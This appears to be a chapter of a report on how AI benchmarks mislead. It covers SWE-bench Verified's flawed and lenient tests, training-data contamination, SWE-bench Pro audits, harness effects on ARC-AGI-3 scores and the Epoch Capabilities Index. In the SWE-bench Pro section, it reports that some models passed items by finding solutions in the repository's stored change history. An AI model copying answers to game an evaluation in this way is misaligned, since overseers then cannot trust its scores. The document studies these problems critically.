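2. The agent finds the function, edits it and submits a patch, which lists the lines to add and remove. It never sees the tests that will grade its work.
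3. The grader applies the patch and adds the tests from the original pull request. One of them checks that `kernS` now returns 2x/(x−1) for the user's expression. That test fails on the old code and should pass on the repaired code.
4. The grader also runs tests that passed before the fix and should still pass, in case the patch has damaged something else.
5. The agent solves the item if every test in both groups passes. There is no partial credit.

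An agent can repair `kernS` in any way, since the test checks only what the function returns. The benchmark's score is the percentage of items solved, calculated without anyone reading the code.

### What the 500 items sample

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) of the research group Epoch AI found that nearly half of the benchmark's items come from a single repository, Django, a framework for building websites. The five largest repositories supply over 80% of the items and the five smallest about 8%. Bug fixes make up 87% of the items, new features 9% and reorganisations of existing code 4%. Half the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

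Most of the fixes are small. OpenAI's annotators estimated how long each would take an experienced engineer who knew the code:

| Estimated time | Share of items | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |

Only three items had an estimate above four hours. The estimates may be too low. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had engineers fix four items from the quickest group, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

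This mix results from how the benchmark's makers chose the items. A pull request that resolves an issue and includes its own tests is likely to be a small, isolated repair. The annotators then removed issues with vague descriptions, although working out what a vague request means is part of an engineer's job. Each filter made the grading fairer but left the sample less representative of software engineering as a whole.

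Researchers disagree about whether some items are also too easy because the issue includes a proposed fix. Aleithan and colleagues, whom Brand and Denain discuss, count these proposals as leaked solutions. Brand and Denain reply that users who report bugs often suggest fixes, and that many projects ask them to. Their reply is convincing if the benchmark is meant to measure resolving issues as they arrive, but less so if it is meant to measure diagnosing faults without help.

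Brand and Denain conclude that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small to medium issues in Python repositories on its own. That ability is much narrower than software engineering, and the evidence for it depends on the tests being correct and the model not having seen the answers.

### Tests that reject correct work

By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the items. It audited the 138 items, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each item, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious defects in 59.4%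 of the 138 items.

In 35.5% of the audited items, the tests enforced a detail of the original fix that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task is to add type information to the diagrams produced by pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests load a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the issue didn't describe. One SymPy pull request fixed three separate issues, and the tests check all three, but the benchmark item describes only one. A further 5.1% had assorted faults.

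The 59.4% figure applies to the 138 items that a strong model had trouble with, and the rate across the whole benchmark is lower. About 82 items were affected, or 16% of the 500. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362, but o3 solved them consistently, so their tests must accept at least some solutions.

Brand and Denain had estimated an error rate of only 5% to 10% eight months earlier. They reviewed 40 of the 85 items that none of five leading agents could solve, found 14 invalid, and extrapolated. OpenAI used a larger sample and more reviewers per item, and included items that o3 solved only some of the time. Brand and Denain's method could easily miss faulty items that a model may occasionally pass, for instance by guessing the right name. OpenAI's figure is therefore more reliable, though both figures depend on how much an engineer should be expected to infer from a short bug report.

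Defects of this kind lower scores because the grader fails agents that have done the work. If no agent could pass the 82 items without inside knowledge, an agent without that knowledge could score at most about 84%.

### Contamination

The issues and their fixes are public, so a model may have seen the fixes during training. Jimenez and colleagues found little sign of this in 2023, when most models did about as well on fixes made since the start of that year as on older ones. But the best of those models solved only about 5% of the items even when told which files to edit, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

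In 2026, OpenAI tested for memorized items in three newer models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each item, GPT-5 received the description, the fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to get the tested model to reveal what it remembered. A judge model rated how much of each answer was new information, and a further check looked for cases in which GPT-5 had revealed too much itself. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some items. Given only an item's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected rule for valid Django usernames and the line numbers of the change.

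Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the code word for word. This is weaker evidence, because the comment was in the public repository until the fix deleted it. The model's training data clearly included the project's code, but not necessarily the fix.

Transcripts like these show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much this exposure raised their scores. One indication is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue doesn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

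In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the repositories to estimate the size of the effect. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote some of it, without changing what the code did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. A translator converted the agent's edits back to the original names, so the usual tests could grade them.

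| Model | Original repository | Disguised repository |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |

Chen and colleagues ran Gemini only on the 300 items with the clearest signs of leakage, so its larger drop isn't comparable with the other models' drops. Renaming caused most of the decline in performance, while rewording the issue made almost no difference. In disguised repositories, most of the agents' extra effort went into finding the right place in the code. On one Django item, the agent took 217 actions in the disguised repository, compared with 37 in the original, and submitted the same patch.

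To check whether the disguise had simply made the code harder to work with, Chen and colleagues also disguised the repositories for 110 issues newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model's score stayed at 17.3%. This supports the contamination explanation only weakly, because the model solved just 19 of these issues. If the disguise had cut this score by the same proportion as it did on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved four or five fewer, a difference that chance could hide.

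The experiment also doesn't separate memory of the fix from general familiarity with Django. A model that has memorized the fix can reproduce it without solving the problem. Familiarity with Django is more like an engineer's years of experience, and it is useful to a company that builds websites with Django. But the score will overstate how well the model would do on a company's private code.

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to identify contaminated items one by one. They tested whether a model could complete rare snippets of code that recur within a repository, since success suggests that the repository was in its training data. They also checked whether the fix was still in the repository at the model's training cutoff. Without the items that met both conditions, the scores of the ten best submissions fell by more than a fifth on fixes estimated to take one to four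 hours. SWE-bench Verified has only about 40 fixes of that length, and the ones that remained may have been harder for other reasons. The loss was also smaller for newer models, at 5% for those from 2025 compared with 40% for those from 2023.

Contamination is therefore certain, but it is unclear how much it affects the scores of the strongest models. Three of the four models that Chen and colleagues tested are small and cheap, and a stronger model may rely less on memorization.

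### Passing the tests and getting merged

A test suite can also be too lenient. The grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) reran the patches of three coding tools against all of each project's tests. On average, 7.8% of the patches that had passed failed. They then searched for patches that behaved differently from the human fix, and estimated that lenient testing had raised the tools' scores by about 6 percentage points.

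*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect. It used a language model to write plausible but wrong patches that the existing tests accepted, and then to write new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents that had previously passed, about one in five. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped to fifth place.

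Some of those rejections are open to dispute. In one item, an agent has to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The original test uses only passwords stored as text. The new one also includes passwords stored in other forms, such as whole numbers, and 25 patches fail it. Yu and colleagues regard these patches as wrong because the human fix converts the password to text. But the issue, as they summarise it, doesn't mention non-text passwords, so one could equally argue that the new test checks for something nobody asked for. A stricter test catches more bad work, but it also risks rejecting more good work unless the description becomes more precise too.

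Even perfect tests would check only how the code behaves. Maintainers also care whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions and is adequately documented. METR's *Research Update* (2025) distinguishes algorithmic scoring, in which a program runs tests, from holistic scoring, in which a person judges whether the work is good enough to use. It compared the two on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken the human developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. Reviewers examined 15 of its pull requests in detail and found none ready to merge.

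Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four mergeable, so the agent had done much of the work. The study was very small, the reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards.

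In March 2026 METR published a larger comparison that used SWE-bench Verified itself. Four active maintainers of three of its repositories (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the items. The changes came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. METR told them to ignore missing tests, an instruction that favoured the agents.

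Maintainers are not consistent, and a strict reviewer on a bad day might reject anyone's work. METR therefore also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of these. An agent whose work was as good as the human fixes could thus expect to score 68%, and METR rescaled every agent's result so that this level became 100%:

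$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{share of items where maintainers accepted the agent's change}}{0.68}$$

An agent with acceptable changes on 34% of the items gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the scores were still about 24 points lower on average than those from the automatic tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Some of the rejected changes were only untidy or ignored the project's style, but others broke different parts of the code or didn't fix the bug.

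The correction is sensible but imprecise. With only 47 human fixes, sampling error alone means the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. Across that range, the adjusted score of the agent in the example would fall from 62% to 42%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The correction also treats every rejected human fix as noise, although some of the fixes are many years old and the projects' standards may have changed since.

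METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests, which looks risky given the faults OpenAI had found in the tests. Maintainers reviewed 31 such changes, covering 27 items, and found a valid change for only one item. This result is consistent with OpenAI's audit, since an agent can fail a faulty test and also be wrong, and METR hadn't picked the 31 changes at random.

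METR does not present its result as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. Better instructions might have removed many of the complaints about style, and newer models may write tidier code. The study does show, however, that a score of 60% can't be read as the share of real issues that an agent can resolve without further help.

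### Why the errors do not cancel

Overly strict tests lower an agent's score, while contamination and the gap between passing and mergeable work raise it. It is tempting to hope that the errors roughly balance. Let *C* be the share of items that an agent could complete properly without having seen the answers. Let *m* be the share that it completes properly but the tests reject, and *w* the share that it passes only because it remembers the answer or because the tests overlook what is wrong. Then

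$$\text{score} = C - m + w$$

The score equals *C* only when *m* and *w* are equal, and nothing ensures that they are. The value of *m* depends on how the benchmark's tests were written and how closely an agent's habits match the original programmers', while *w* depends on the agent's training data and how carefully it writes code. Even if they matched for one agent, they would probably differ for another.

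The errors also interact, because remembering a fix is most useful on an item with a faulty test. Suppose that 16 of 100 items have tests that require a function name the task description doesn't mention, and that two equally skilled agents each write correct fixes for 75 of the 84 sound items and 14 of the 16 faulty ones. Both should score 89%. The agent that has never seen the fixes scores 75%, while the agent that remembers ten of the names scores 85%. The second agent looks much better, though the two differ only in what they saw in training. OpenAI argued similarly that further gains on the real benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to its items.

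Fixing only one fault can make the score less accurate. If *w* is larger than *m*, a benchmark maker who fixes only the strict tests will raise scores that were already too high as a measure of mergeable work. The available estimates can't be combined to find the net error, because they come from different agents and use different standards, from "passes the project's other tests" to "a maintainer would accept it".

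### Replacing one benchmark with another

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025) designed it to avoid the known faults. Its 1,865 items come from 41 repositories, and the average fix changes 107 lines in four files. To limit contamination, the public items come only from projects whose licences discourage commercial use in training, and 276 items come from start-ups' private code. To avoid unfair tests, people added a list of requirements to each item and, where necessary, the function names that the tests expect.

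In early results, GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the 731 public items but only 15.7% of the private ones. The gap could come from the model's familiarity with the public code or from harder problems in the private code, and the scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's recommendation, described an audit of 100 random items. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. One item was supposed to let people register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. In another item, the developers had accidentally made an "is not one of" check behave like "is one of", and the benchmark had copied the tests from before they corrected the mistake, so an agent that got the logic right would fail.

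Later in 2026, OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which covers the 731 public items. The best score on them had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious items, which two groups then reviewed. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken (27.4% of the public set), while software engineers, five per item, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The faults included strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions and tests that let incomplete work pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports a case in which the description specified one space and the hidden test required two. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and didn't name a successor.

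The top score of 80.3% is suspicious. It corresponds to about 587 items, but by the lower count only 531 were sound, so the model passed at least 56 broken ones. Lenient tests can explain about 30 of those. The model must have passed the others despite tests or descriptions that should have made it fail, whether by luck, by good guesses about the project's habits or by knowing the answer. Copying is a real possibility. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index because some models found the solution in the project's stored history of changes. After the firm substituted another test, one agent's index score rose from 65 to 76 and it overtook a rival. A tester can prevent this kind of copying by deleting the later history and cutting off network access, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes. The page still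 labels the benchmark "Flawed".

SWE-bench Pro had harder items and better protection against contamination, but OpenAI still estimated that about 30% of its public items were broken. Both benchmarks take their tests from pull requests, where a programmer wrote them to check one particular change rather than every possible solution. Harder items don't fix this problem, since Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for about the same share of items in SWE-bench Pro as in SWE-bench Verified. Adding requirements helps with strict tests, but it also tells the agent things that an engineer would have had to work out, which narrows the construct again.

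A new benchmark therefore needs its own audit before anyone relies on it. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard should be published with audit results, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of items. Some developers already do part of this. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened three SWE-bench benchmarks for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the suspect items out of its headline scores.

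Another approach is to stop reusing old pull requests. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had working engineers write 100 new change requests, each with its own grader, for 87 open-source projects. Before release, every grader had to give full marks to a reference solution and zero to an unchanged repository. The graders also check for faults that would make a maintainer reject the change, and 76 of the tasks remain private. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. However, Pigott chose final tasks that were difficult for current models, so these scores are weak evidence of what share of ordinary change requests the same agents could complete.

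## ARC-AGI-3: separating the model from its harness

An agent that knows Django well has a head start on nearly half of SWE-bench Verified, and its score doesn't show how quickly it would learn a framework it had never seen. Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that the word "intelligence" should refer to this ability to learn. A developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data, but the system may be useless at everything else. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". If two systems start with the same built-in knowledge and get the same experience, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

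The ARC-AGI tests (short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) are Chollet's attempt to measure this. In the first two versions, from 2019 and 2025, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released the third version in March 2026. It consists of games, so an agent's score also depends on how its harness carries information from one move to the next.

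### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, describes games in which the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. The instructions tell it that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge of the world would be of little use. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one that teaches the controls. Later levels combine what the player has learned.

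Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test AI companies' models and keeps another 55 for its annual competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, which limits what a developer can gain by studying the public set.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game without any training, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, but the average person does much worse.

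### Scoring one game

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a human baseline. If the baseline for level *l* is *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, the level score is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

Because the ratio is squared, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25% for the level. The cap stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. The formula as printed allows up to 132% for a level, although the accompanying text gives a maximum of 115%. The game score is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number, and it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

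Here is an invented game with five levels, the number in the foundation's own examples:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 24 | 30 | 64% | 1.92 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | not completed | 0% | 0 |

The agent scores 5.17 out of 15, or 34%. It would have scored 67% if it had finished the same four levels at human pace. Another agent could also get about 34% by playing three levels almost perfectly and never finishing the fourth, so the total score can't be used to tell whether an agent learns slowly or gets stuck. On level 5, the tester stops the agent after 200 actions, five times the baseline, because finishing that slowly would earn at most 4% for the level.

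The baseline is the median action count among only the people who completed the level, using the slower of the two middle players when the number of people is even. OpenAI's researchers estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set, so a score of 100% is well above ordinary human performance.

The score also leaves out how much computation an agent uses between moves, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. The best run by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The foundation chose to count only actions, which allows a direct comparison between people and machines. But Chollet's definition also mentions prior experience, and the comparison is uneven there because an action count doesn't include what a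 model learned in training.

### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among frontier models, with 0.5%. The table shows how scores on the semi-private games rose after that. The figures come from the foundation's paper, ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. "Standard" is the foundation's common harness, and "Provider Adapter" is a harness that uses the model developer's own memory features.

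| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize lists a score of 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but this is so far above the standard score that it almost certainly came from the adapter.

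The adapter exists because of a dispute in July. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, could barely play these games. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its researchers traced much of the trouble to the official harness:

1. Before each move, the model reasons privately and then writes a short reply containing its action.
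2. The harness keeps the reply but deletes the private reasoning. On the next move, the model can see what it did but not the plan or insight behind it.
3. When the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest part, so the model also loses its early moves and what they revealed.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI published only their combined effect, so it isn't clear how much each setting contributed.

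This result also casts doubt on an earlier diagnosis. ARC Prize had found three systematic reasoning errors in 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored under 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. For GPT-5.5 at least, some of those errors may have come from a harness that kept deleting the model's reasoning.

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

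| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than it did with maximum effort on the standard harness. The harness could also explain the odd drop from "none" to "low" in the standard column. A model with private reasoning switched off has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At "low", some of that thinking moves into private reasoning, which the harness doesn't keep. The adapter also seems to help in ways other than retaining reasoning. In the top row, it added more than 60 points with little or no private reasoning to retain, presumably because it handles the growing record better.

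### What each number measures

Each of these scores measures a model together with its harness, because a model can't play a game without something that shows it the screen and records its moves. The standard score measures how well a model plays when it has to decide what to write down. The adapter score measures the system that a developer sells. The 37-point gap between Astra's two scores reflects how badly the standard harness suits that model, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

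The fit also differs between models. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about ten points on the standard harness and trails it by two with the adapters. The adapter scores are so close to the ceiling that a two-point difference means little, but the standard harness clearly created a gap between two systems that score nearly the same when each uses its own memory features.

The foundation argues that a common harness is fairer because a company can't raise its score by hiring better harness engineers if every model has the same minimal interface. It also holds that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need outside help with a new task. Its best evidence comes from a harness built at Duke University, which let the model run Python code to search its history of moves. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored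 0% with or without it. Because the gain didn't carry over, it seems to reflect the engineers' ingenuity more than the model's.

The foundation also concludes from the Duke result that reading the grid isn't what holds models back. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues the opposite, that perception matters more than planning. The Duke result can't settle this, because a model that can run code on past screens can also use that code to find the objects on them. If perception is the main obstacle, a large part of the score reflects perception, which the designers meant to exclude.

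It is also unclear whether memory is part of what the test is meant to measure. The foundation's *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the launch, listed memory among the abilities the new test would require. By that definition, a harness that manages the model's memory does part of the work being tested. The paper that accompanied the launch doesn't include memory among its four components (exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution). If memory isn't part of the construct, deleting the model's reasoning after every move makes the test harder for an irrelevant reason.

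OpenAI defends provider settings by arguing that they match real use. It trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning and keeps that reasoning in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, so few of its customers would use the model as the standard harness tested it. A common harness may not be neutral either. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a disagreement over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface, without features that Anthropic's interface already offered.

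Chollet conceded much of this in his reply, which The Decoder also reports. Harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format are still not allowed. General settings that any customer can switch on are acceptable, even if they differ between companies, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. This seems the right rule, because a harness written by someone who has played the games can contain hints about them, while a setting that OpenAI developed for all its users can't. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

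The standard score is more useful to a buyer who plans to connect several models to the same simple software. The adapter score is better for finding out what AI can do now, because the standard score would have badly understated what GPT-6 Astra could do. The adapter score is also better for judging whether a model is capable of something dangerous, since failure with an unsuitable harness is poor evidence that the model would fail with a better one.

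Claims about progress between models should compare scores from the same harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without naming the harness in that sentence. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for relying on this figure when the same model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's own harness. On that standard harness, the gain over GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% two months earlier was 55 points, which is very large but well short of the 92 points implied by the 99.9% score.

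### Custom harnesses, budgets and repeated attempts

A harness designed for these games can raise scores more than the provider settings do. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, against 13.33% in the official test and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. Part of the rise came from rerunning every game on which the model scored below 80, with more reasoning effort, and keeping the higher score.

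Repeated attempts can move a score a long way in either direction, depending on how the tester counts them. If an agent has a chance *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, then over *k* attempts

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad P(\text{all succeed}) = p^k$$

If an agent has a 0.6 probability of success on each of eight independent attempts, it has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once and a 1.7% chance of succeeding every time. The gap is smaller for real agents because some tasks are consistently easy for them and others are consistently hard. GPT-4o's score for succeeding in all eight attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks was almost 25%. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have been 2%.

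Larger computing budgets often bring gains that are modest relative to the extra computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the first version of the test with the smaller budget and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. A reader who saw only the second score would not know that the last 12 points took so much more computation.

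Extra thinking can also hurt performance, as it did in most of the runs in Kapoor and Stroebl's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). They varied the model, harness and benchmark but ran every agent on the same underlying software, which removes many accidental differences between tests. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that the effect of effort depends on the harness, so no general rule is likely to hold. Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points on the standard harness but less than one with the adapter.

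Two of Astra's six runs on the standard harness cost more than $48,000 each, while Kapoor and Stroebl's whole study cost about $40,000. Few testers can afford to repeat a run at that price, so small differences between scores on ARC-AGI-3 deserve little weight.

### Learning ability or practice

Models may have improved so quickly because they became better at learning, or because developers prepared them for games of this type. The foundation calls the second possibility domain-specific overfitting, and believes it affected the first two versions of the test. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of plain numbers, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses the same colours for those numbers, but the instructions had mentioned neither the test nor the colours. This kind of overfitting can happen without leaked answers, because a developer can have a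 model invent puzzles in the same style, check the solutions automatically, and train on millions of these puzzles.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition entry built on an open model that fits on a single graphics card. The agents test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves and save what they learn in files. The best entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, above GPT-6 Astra's standard score, though the conditions differ too much for a close comparison. Frieder didn't train the model on the test games, but did adapt the system extensively to this kind of task and credits the result to many separate choices. This shows that a high score doesn't require a model with frontier-level general ability. It doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic got their scores in the same way, and outsiders can't check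 because the companies don't publish their training data.

The transcripts show that GPT-6 Astra learns within a game. It invented a compact notation for the positions of objects and the effects of its actions. In a separate test where it could write code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and moving guards as it encountered them. With the adapter, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games. But frontier models that work out a game's rules generally play it about as efficiently as people do.

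It is harder to tell whether this ability extends beyond such games. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended. This is useful evidence from a different format, but it is a single success with a different harness. Results within the ARC-AGI series also give reason for doubt. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.4%. The harness may account for some of this discrepancy, but the results should agree more closely if both benchmarks measure a single ability to learn.

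ARC Prize regards Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that it is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither. This position is reasonable, but it fits poorly with the foundation's description of the series as a measure of the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. If a system can close the measured gap without being AGI, the test measured only part of the gap. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects more generally that defining intelligence through one class of puzzle risks measuring aptitude for that class. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), who had argued for years that AI needs explicit models, was impressed that Astra builds them for the games. He called the robustness of that ability the key open question, however, and expected many failures on open-ended work.

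The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can invent new ideas rather than apply known ones.

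## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one score from many benchmarks

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in six months, partly because of a change of harness. A benchmark like this is useful for comparing models only for a short time, because at first they all score near zero and later they all score near 100%. Models released a few years apart may have no informative test in common, which makes it hard to judge how much better one is.

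*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method for putting models and benchmarks on one numerical scale, which makes it possible to compare two models that have no benchmarks in common. Epoch AI, whose researchers wrote the paper with colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines the results of 41 benchmarks into a single "general capability" score.

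### How the scale works

The method is a version of the item response model in which each whole benchmark counts as one item. It also gives every benchmark a slope:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

*C* is the capability of model *m*, and *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes that point. A benchmark of very similar tasks tends to have a steep slope, because a model that can do one task can do most of the others. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a shallow slope.

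Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. The first two rows below come from Epoch, and the other two use the same formula for higher capabilities.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
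| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

A model needs about 13 more points of ECI to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML.

An analyst can also use the formula to estimate a model's capability from its score. Suppose one model has been tested only on WeirdML, where it scored 59%, and another only on ARC-AGI, where it scored 90%. Their estimated capabilities are 150 and about 156, so the second model is probably more capable. The analyst needs the difficulty and slope of each benchmark for this, and those come from other models tested on both. As in the simpler model, a computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known scores.

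Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score close to 0% or 100% gives little information about a model's capability.

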